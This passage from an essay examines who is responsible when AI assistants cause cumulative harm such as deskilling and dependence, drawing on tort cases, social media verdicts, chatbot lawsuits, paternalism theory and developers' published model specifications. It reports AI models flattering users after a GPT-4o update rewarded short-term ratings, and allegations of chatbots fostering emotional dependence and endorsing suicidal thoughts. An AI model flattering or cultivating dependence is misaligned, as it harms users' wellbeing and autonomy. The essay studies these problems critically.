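If responsibility depended only on what a company knew, its safest policy would be to build forgetful assistants and run no studies. The usual remedy is to also ask what the company should have known. That doesn't require every assistant to remember everything, since some people prefer a forgetful one for privacy and accept that it won't notice patterns in their use.

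The role is the hardest condition to settle. Someone who sells carpentry lessons has a duty to make the buyer a better carpenter, which someone who sells saws does not have. Similarly, a company that advertises its assistant as a tutor or a friend has taken on more responsibility than a company that sells a tool for writing code.

The programmer's employer also meets all four conditions, arguably better than anyone else. It chose the assistant, set her deadlines, and had reviewers read her code every week. Training junior staff is also ordinarily an employer's job. A manager who had asked her to work without AI one Friday a month would have discovered the problem by February.

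Many people would blame the developer rather than the model. Whether a model can be blamed at all is controversial, and it can't pay compensation. The developer also decided what the model would learn to do, what it could remember and what would count as a good answer. Saying that the model could have acted differently mostly means that the developer could have trained it differently.

### The user's own share

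The programmer is an adult, and nobody forced her to ask for finished code. She knew that skills take practice. She also knew better than anyone what she wanted from her career, yet she never told the assistant. Her colleague had the same tool and kept his skills up in the evenings. If the year had gone well, she would rightly have taken the credit, so it is hard for her to blame the assistant when it goes badly.

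Relieving her of responsibility would also have a drawback, because a company that has to answer for whether she can work alone has a reason to monitor how she works and decide how much finished code is good for her. Many people would rather take the blame for their own bad habits than have a software company manage those habits.

This argument assumes that the person stays capable of running her own affairs, but a long series of requests may weaken that ability. The objection has little force for the programmer, who could no longer write a date function but could still decide whether to learn. If somebody had told her in July what was happening, she could have thought it over and changed her habits. The objection has more force for the student who keeps reinstalling his chatbot app, because he has less control. It is stronger still for the people in Anthropic's records who asked Claude whether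 to shower or eat first, because they had stopped practising how to make decisions. Telling such a person "you chose this" is a weaker answer at the hundredth request than at the first.

One reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be in no state to judge whether he can drive, but he is still to blame because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he had the car. In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas objects that people often could not have foreseen, when they made the earlier choice, what it would lead to. Drinkers know what alcohol does, but someone in her first month with an AI assistant may not know what a year of it does. This excuse will get weaker as the effects become common knowledge.

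The programmer can be responsible for her habits without reducing what the company owed her, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them. If a driver reading a text message hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road without looking, both have been careless.

### Bartenders, bookmakers and doctors

People who serve customers faced this problem long before AI, and the law treats them differently depending on what they know and what they have promised.

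In many US states, dram-shop laws make a bar liable if it serves someone who is visibly drunk and that person then injures someone else. Many states give the drinker no claim for his own injuries. The duty usually depends on what the bartender can see that evening, so a customer who drinks four beers every night for twenty years without appearing drunk never triggers it.

Florida's law is an exception. It generally protects bars that serve adults, but not a bar that knowingly serves someone "habitually addicted" to alcohol. In *Ellis v. N.G.N. of Tampa* (1991), the Florida Supreme Court held that if a bar served someone many drinks on many occasions, a jury may infer that it knew of the addiction. The series of sales can therefore help establish the bar's duty. An assistant with memory could recognise a pattern across conversations, as a bartender recognises a regular, but an assistant without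 memory could not.

Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, lost about £2 million betting with the bookmaker William Hill. He had recognised his problem and asked the company to exclude him. An employee told him that it would close his telephone account for six months, but it did not, and he kept betting. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the High Court held that bookmakers have no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves. William Hill did owe Calvert a duty because it had promised to exclude him, and it had breached that duty. But the judge awarded no damages, finding that Calvert would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed later that year.

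Both parts of the ruling are relevant to AI. If the programmer's assistant had agreed on Sunday, at her request, to refuse to write finished code for her, she would have a much stronger complaint when it wrote some on Monday. And a developer could argue, as William Hill did, that a customer it turned away would have gone straight to a competitor. This may well be true when one company acts alone, but every company could use the same argument to excuse itself.

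Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at a Melbourne casino in 2005 and 2006. The casino had courted him with a private jet and rebates on his losses, although he had a history of problem gambling. He claimed that the casino had unconscionably exploited a special weakness, not that it had been negligent. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected his claim. It found that he could make rational decisions in his own interests, including the decision to stay away, and that he had negotiated his terms like a businessman. It also held that he had to show that the casino actually knew of his disadvantage and took advantage of it, not just that it ought to have known.

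A doctor's duty begins much earlier, when she accepts a patient and before anything has gone wrong, and it covers the course of treatment. Guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, makes a doctor responsible for any repeat prescription she signs, even if a colleague started the treatment. She can't justify a fortieth packet of sleeping pills by saying that the patient asked for it and that one more packet would do little harm.

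A patient who has done wrong may still have a claim against the supplier. In *Tug Valley Pharmacy v. All Plaintiffs Below* (2015), West Virginia's highest court let people who had become addicted to opioids sue the doctors and pharmacies that supplied them, even though they admitted breaking drug laws. The court left the jury to compare the fault on each side.

The doctor's duty best matches what users might want from an assistant, but assistants mostly lack a doctor's training, records and power to refuse, as well as the permission to ask personal questions that patients give in return for care. A general-purpose assistant today falls somewhere between a doctor and a bookmaker. It often has more information about its users than a bookmaker would, but its maker has promised them less than a doctor would.

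### Verdicts on social media

In 2026, an American jury for the first time held social media companies liable for addicting a user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Fortune (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days before finding Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each. According to MLex, her lawyers said the jurors had split ten to two.

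In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jurors answered yes to all seven questions about YouTube. They found that its negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, and that it knew, or should have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. They also found that a reasonable company would have warned users and that YouTube did not. The finding about what users would realise points to the same gap in the programmer's consent, because a person can't accept a danger she doesn't know about. The jury also applied a "should have known" standard, which Kakavas could not rely on.

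This verdict did depend on cumulative use. Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld it in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that the design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what she viewed. So her lawyers did not need to identify a harmful video, just as the programmer can't identify a harmful request. The companies had relied on the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields web companies from liability for what their users post. Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

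Critics think the verdict was a mistake. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects to get around Section 230, and that experts dispute the science of social media addiction. One verdict is also weak evidence of how other juries would decide. The Daily Journal reports that the next test plaintiff settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment. Settlements then ended the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

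Other cases are at an earlier stage or concern a different issue. In February, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the K.G.M. verdict, but TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026) describes the New Mexico case as a child-safety case.

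In the largest outcome so far, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to about $17 billion to settle with a coalition of states and territories that had accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use by children. The terms limit total use directly. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. But JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the agreement sets no legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions. Other companies' duties are therefore no clearer than before.

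### Lawsuits over chatbots

In the best-known companion chatbot case, a Florida teenager died by suicide after using Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but did not decide liability (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) counts the case among a growing number of online addiction lawsuits and warns that early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI later settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), and by October 2026 it was bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

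OpenAI faces many more claims. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Most of these complaints are about particular answers, which a lawyer can point to in a transcript. Some plaintiffs also complain about the pattern of use. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence and isolate their client from friends and family. He had called the chatbot his "bestie", and they say it promised to be with him forever.

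In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. The main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to increase engagement and build dependency, and they mention harm to critical thinking. These remain allegations. In April, a federal court ruled against OpenAI in a case about a man who killed his mother and himself, but it decided only whether the case should wait for related ones in state court (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

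| Case | Outcome | Did it turn on cumulative use? |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Verdict for the plaintiff, under appeal | Yes |
| States against Meta | Settlement without admission of wrongdoing | Central to the claims, but no court ruled on it |
| California against TikTok | Tentative ruling that the case can proceed | Central to the claims, not yet decided |
| Florida family against Character.AI | Most claims survived, then a settlement | Part of the claims, never decided |
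| Coordinated cases against OpenAI | Pending | In some complaints, alongside harmful answers |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Pending | A smaller part of the claims |

The K.G.M. verdict would give the programmer little encouragement. She was an adult, her assistant had no features designed to keep her scrolling, and its answers were good. Courts are also reluctant to compensate her kind of loss. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man sued his schools after graduating from high school with the reading level of about a ten-year-old. His teachers had seen him almost every day for years, and teaching him to read was their job. The California Court of Appeal still dismissed his claim, partly because it saw no workable standard for judging teaching and partly because so many other things affect whether a child learns. A company that sold the programmer correct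 code, and never offered to teach her anything, would have an easier defence than the schools did.

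## What can an assistant do without overriding the person?

A court would probably not compensate the programmer, but her assistant could have helped her long before she had anything to complain about. It is harder to say how. Suppose it had refused to write the date function at ten in the morning and told her to learn to do it herself. She had a task to close, and one more function would have done her no noticeable harm. The assistant would also have wrongly refused her colleague, who practises every evening, and the senior engineer, who no longer wants to code. An assistant that considers only the current request avoids these mistakes, but it also writes 4,600 pieces of finished code for someone who wanted to be able to work alone.

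### Soft and hard paternalism

*Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choice for her own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two forms. A *soft paternalist* interferes only to prevent a choice that isn't voluntary, or to find out whether it is. A *hard paternalist* will also override a choice that is informed and voluntary. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, only a hard paternalist would keep holding him back.

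Feinberg held that ignorance, pressure, or a passing state such as drunkenness can make a choice less than voluntary. He required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was more serious or harder to reverse. The programmer knew what she was getting each time she asked for a function, but she didn't know what a year of asking would do to her skill. A soft paternalist may therefore tell her. If she understands and still asks for finished code, refusing would be hard paternalism. Because she can recover the skill with practice, her choice doesn't have to be highly voluntary.

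The student who keeps reinstalling his chatbot app already knows the important facts. A soft paternalist could still ask him at one in the morning whether he really wants to go on, because he is tired and has said he wants to stop. Blocking him would go beyond soft paternalism, unless he had asked for the block himself on Sunday.

Critics of the distinction between soft and hard paternalism point out that nobody chooses with full information and a perfectly clear head. If every shortfall counted as a reason to interfere, a soft paternalist could override almost any choice and claim to be serving the person's real wishes. Feinberg answered that a choice only has to be voluntary enough for the risk involved. A request for a date function easily meets that standard. The decision to ask for finished code all year has more at stake, so an assistant has reason to check that choice.

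### What developers have published

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. The document says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it. The document makes an exception if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in her interest.

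The programmer never said she wanted to learn to code, so Claude would have to infer it. On her first day, Claude should just write the function. By March, an assistant with memory could see that she had asked for well over a thousand pieces of code and written almost none herself. But a junior developer who dislikes coding and hopes to become a manager might have the same log. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The best reading of the document seems to be that Claude should ask her.

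Claude is also meant to consider the goal behind a request. That wouldn't help here, because the programmer's goal in asking for the function was to close a task. Her conflicting wish to work alone would come under a separate consideration, the user's wellbeing, which includes her long-term flourishing. However, a company that deploys Claude may restrict its default behaviour for a plausible business reason, so if her employer told Claude to return code without commentary, it would normally comply.

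OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

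*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passage closest to the programmer's case. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond if she saw consequences she had overlooked or had more time to think. If she might regret sending an angry email, for instance, GPT can say so. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to soft paternalism. GPT could warn the programmer in March, but it couldn't start withholding code because it expected her to be sorry in December.

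The angry email is an easier case than hers, because the danger is visible in a single message. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The new guidance on memory may help her more. OpenAI wants past conversations to help the model understand what a user prefers, so if she had once mentioned that she hoped to learn, GPT should take that into account months later. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that only use will show how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

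Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 focuses instead on keeping people in control of very capable AI. The 37-page document will guide Microsoft's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The programmer was always in control in the sense that she could stop her assistant at any moment, but she couldn't work once it had stopped.

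### Asking once

The simplest measure is to ask the programmer a question in the first week, such as "Do you want finished code, or do you want to learn as we go?" The assistant saves the answer and treats it as an instruction for later requests, so the programmer doesn't have to repeat it.

The assistant should ask once and not lecture every time, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one beginner in ten is like the programmer, and each piece of finished code leaves such a person 3 units worse off overall, as in the worked example. Over a year of 4,600 requests she loses 13,800 units, an average of 1,380 per beginner. If a single question annoys everyone by 1 unit, and only a tenth of the people like her change their habits because of it, the average gain is still 137 units. A warning on every request that annoys people by half a unit each time adds up to 2,300 units of annoyance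 per beginner over the year, which is more than the entire loss it could prevent.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes similar instructions for larger choices. The AI would act as an adviser, not a decision-maker, and would often ask about a person's situation before giving advice. Forethought warns that an AI that does this too much can become annoying or push an agenda.

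No study seems to have tested whether a saved answer changes what people can do months later. Stating a goal is not enough. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who called themselves dependent on AI were more likely than others to say they used it to improve their abilities. The answer can also go out of date, so the assistant should ask again after a few months. The programmer may not want her employer to know her answer either, and on a company account, a note that she can't yet write her own code could reach her manager.

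### Limits a person sets in advance

On Sunday, the programmer could tell her assistant not to give her finished code before lunch. Limits of this kind substantially reduced social media use in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but nobody appears to have run the same test with AI assistants. OpenAI has let parents set quiet hours on their teenagers' ChatGPT accounts since 2025, so such limits are not technically difficult to build.

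On Monday, she asks for the code anyway. If the assistant gives in at once, the limit is useless, and if it never gives in, she can't change the decision she made on Sunday. A delay would avoid both problems. She could lift the limit at any time, but the change would take effect the next morning.

A one-day delay before the limit is lifted should work if her problem is present bias. On Monday morning she wants the code now, so she wants the limit gone. With the delay, lifting it would only affect Tuesday, so the gain and the loss are both still in the future. She therefore weighs them as she did on Sunday and leaves the limit in place. If she has really changed her mind, she only has to wait a day.

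She would still need a way around the limit in an emergency, and people define emergencies loosely. Allowing two exceptions a week might be a reasonable compromise. She could also easily switch to another company's chatbot, so the limit works only for someone who wants help keeping to it.

### Hints, gaps and visible steps

In the experiments on learning, people who used AI for hints or explanations often kept skills that people who took its answers did not. Developers have built modes to help users learn. In 2025, Anthropic gave its coding tool, Claude Code, a learning style in which it writes most of a program and leaves marked gaps for the user to fill. With the programmer, it could write the database connection and the error handling, and leave her the five lines that read the date.

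The mode takes more time, and a user in a hurry can turn it off. In most of the successful trials, a teacher or researcher chose the kind of help, so the results are a poor guide to how many people would choose a slower mode for themselves when pressed for time.

A less demanding approach is to leave more of the work visible. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with older tools. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas, and a search engine returns sources that the reader has to compare, whereas a chatbot combines all the steps into one answer. They propose moving from general-purpose chatbots to tools for particular tasks. A chatbot could still show the programmer its plan before the code.

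The assistant could also slow her down a little. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which adding friction to an interface, or letting users delegate only some of the steps, changed how people relied on AI. Before showing her the date function, the assistant might ask what the function should return for 29 February in a year that isn't a leap year. Answering takes ten seconds and makes her think about the problem. A question like this might be fine once a day but would be unbearable twenty times a day.

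### Showing people their own use

A monthly summary might show the programmer that she asked for 380 pieces of finished code and wrote 12 herself. Ghosh and colleagues describe deskilling as gradual and hard to see because everyday use makes it feel normal, so a monthly total could reveal a pattern she would miss day to day.

Information alone often has a small effect, though. When the company Opower sent American households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', the economist Hunt Allcott found in 2011 that consumption fell by about 2%. A count of requests also doesn't show whether she can still do the work, which matters most. Her colleague, who is doing well, would get almost the same summary. A ten-minute exercise without AI each month, with the result set beside her score from the first week, would be more informative, though she might find it embarrassing.

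The summary needs little data. Software on her own computer could count the requests by type without sending anything to the developer. Her employer is again a greater worry, because a manager might use the counts in her performance review, which would give her a reason to hide her use or move it to her phone.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT reminds users to take a break during long sessions, which OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* presents as support for healthy use. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

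This would have done nothing for the programmer, because she is an adult, her requests take seconds, and the law excludes tools that serve only purposes such as technical assistance. It would do little for the student, even if he were 17. If he opened the app at one in the morning, the first reminder would appear at four. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so a three-hour threshold probably affects very few people.

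Evidence from social media is discouraging too. Internal TikTok documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, reported by NPR in 2024, show that the company tested a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use. Their average time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Still, a reminder is easy to add and doesn't override anyone. It may also work better in a conversation than in a feed of videos, but someone would have to test that.

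### Pointing to other people

Developers have tried to make assistants encourage other relationships when users rely on AI for comfort. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a section on respecting users' real-world ties. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy.

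OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a training update that more than 170 mental health experts helped develop. The update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80% across several kinds of distress. But these figures measure only what the model wrote, so they don't show whether the man who had stopped calling his sister would now call her.

A referral can also be a way of getting rid of someone. Askell and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they prefer judgement to fixed rules. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when people discussed their feelings, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. If the assistant repeated the same sentence about friends and family every night, the man might learn to skip it.

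The best referrals are probably practical. When the programmer asks why a field in the customer database is sometimes empty, the assistant could answer and add that whoever designed the table may know more about the reason. This advice is useful, and it also starts a conversation with a colleague. In the two-week experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some people turned to others for recipes and work ideas when they had no AI to ask. An assistant could prompt a few such conversations without anyone giving up AI.

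### Ratings that come too early

All these measures depend on training, which usually rewards answers that people like straight away. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and not enough to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

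A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway.

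The update is a different failure from the programmer's case, because flattery is not faithful service. It was also much easier to catch, since users could see the flattery in a single conversation and posted examples within days, whereas the programmer would have had nothing to post in her first week on the job.

One remedy is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation*, found a way to do this without waiting. It works roughly like this:

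1. The assistant answers a request, for example by advising a customer which product to buy.
2. An AI model simulates what happens next, such as the customer buying the product and finding that it lacks a feature she needed.
3. An evaluator rates the original answer in the light of that outcome.
4. Training rewards answers that get good ratings in hindsight.

In a study with human users, assistants trained this way were better at helping people reach their goals than assistants trained on immediate ratings, and people were more satisfied with them. The result is encouraging because the training used only simulated outcomes.

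The programmer's case would be harder to simulate than a bad purchase, which the customer notices on opening the box. In the worked example, one piece of finished code lowers the value of each later task by 0.006, so an evaluator who saw the simulated consequences of that one request would notice nothing. The simulation would have to cover a year of the same behaviour and compare it with a year of explanations. It would also need to predict how much skill a beginner loses, which researchers have not measured over that long a period. If the prediction were wrong, training would reinforce the error.

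Ratings collected at the end of the year avoid the guessing, but the model that gave the answers may be obsolete by then. And if a year of finished code had persuaded the programmer that coding was never worth learning, she would rate the help highly. Training on that rating would reward the assistant for changing her mind. A developer could reduce this risk by also asking people at the start what they hope to be able to do in a year, then checking whether they can do it.

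### Testing an assistant over months

Developers can test some relevant behaviour without involving users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) uses invented requests to test for six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. The assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied considerably between developers.

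Such a test shows what an assistant tends to do in one exchange. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people can become overdependent on AI without misjudging it on any particular occasion, so finding the pattern takes other methods:

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented single requests | Whether the assistant asks, explains and leaves decisions to the user | Any effect on real people | None |
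| Invented histories covering months | Whether the assistant notices a pattern and mentions it | Whether mentioning it helps | None |
| Automated searches of real conversations | How common a pattern of use is | Skills, aims and practice outside the app | Conversations of very many people |
| A second rating weeks later | Regret that the user is aware of | Losses she hasn't noticed | A link between each rating and an earlier conversation |
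| Volunteers who take tests without AI | Lost skills, and their cause if researchers assign the kind of help at random | Effects that appear after the study, and people who wouldn't volunteer | Detailed records of a few people who agreed |

The last method is the most informative, and it intrudes on far fewer people than a search of everyone's conversations. Suppose that 30% of beginners can't manage without the assistant after a year of being given finished code, and a developer hopes that explanations would reduce this to 20%. By the standard sample-size formula, a study with about 300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a third of the volunteers drop out, the developer has to recruit about 900 people in total, which is a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

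The study would still be slow, and companies now release new models every few weeks, but its results would remain useful because they concern the effect of a kind of help, not the quirks of one model. A developer could use a year-long study comparing finished code with explanations to choose a default for beginners, then check each new model in a day with invented histories. Volunteers should be able to see their own results without their employers having access.

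### Who would pay for it?

A sceptic will reply that developers have little reason to do any of this, because they earn more when people use AI more. A company that charges by the amount of text its model processes earns more from a programmer who asks for all her code than from one who writes half of it herself. A company that sells advertising, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in early 2026, can sell more of it when conversations are longer. OpenAI has said that it doesn't optimise for time spent. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says it intends to put user benefit ahead of revenue and of time on the site that does users no good, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

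A company benefits from a user's dependence whether it charges by use or a flat monthly fee. Under a flat fee, a subscriber who asks for less costs less to serve and pays the same, so the company has no reason to want more requests from her. But it does want her to renew, and a programmer who can't work without the assistant is unlikely to cancel.

Some people would certainly pay for an assistant they won't regret, and a company with a reputation for leaving its users more capable could attract parents, schools and people who regret using a competitor's assistant. But buyers can't see this quality when they choose. In the first week, an assistant that writes everything looks better than one that leaves parts for the user to write. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more inclined to return to an AI that took their side. By the time the programmer regrets her choice,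 she may blame herself or the job, and she has no way of knowing whether another assistant would have served her better.

Published results from long studies would help people compare the cumulative effects of assistants without having to experience them first. A buyer could see what share of beginners could still work alone after using each assistant for six months.

The programmer's employer buys her assistant. A firm that expects to need fewer programmers next year has no good reason to pay extra for an assistant that teaches, but a firm that sends junior staff to clients who forbid AI tools does, because it would lose money if those staff arrived unable to write a date function.
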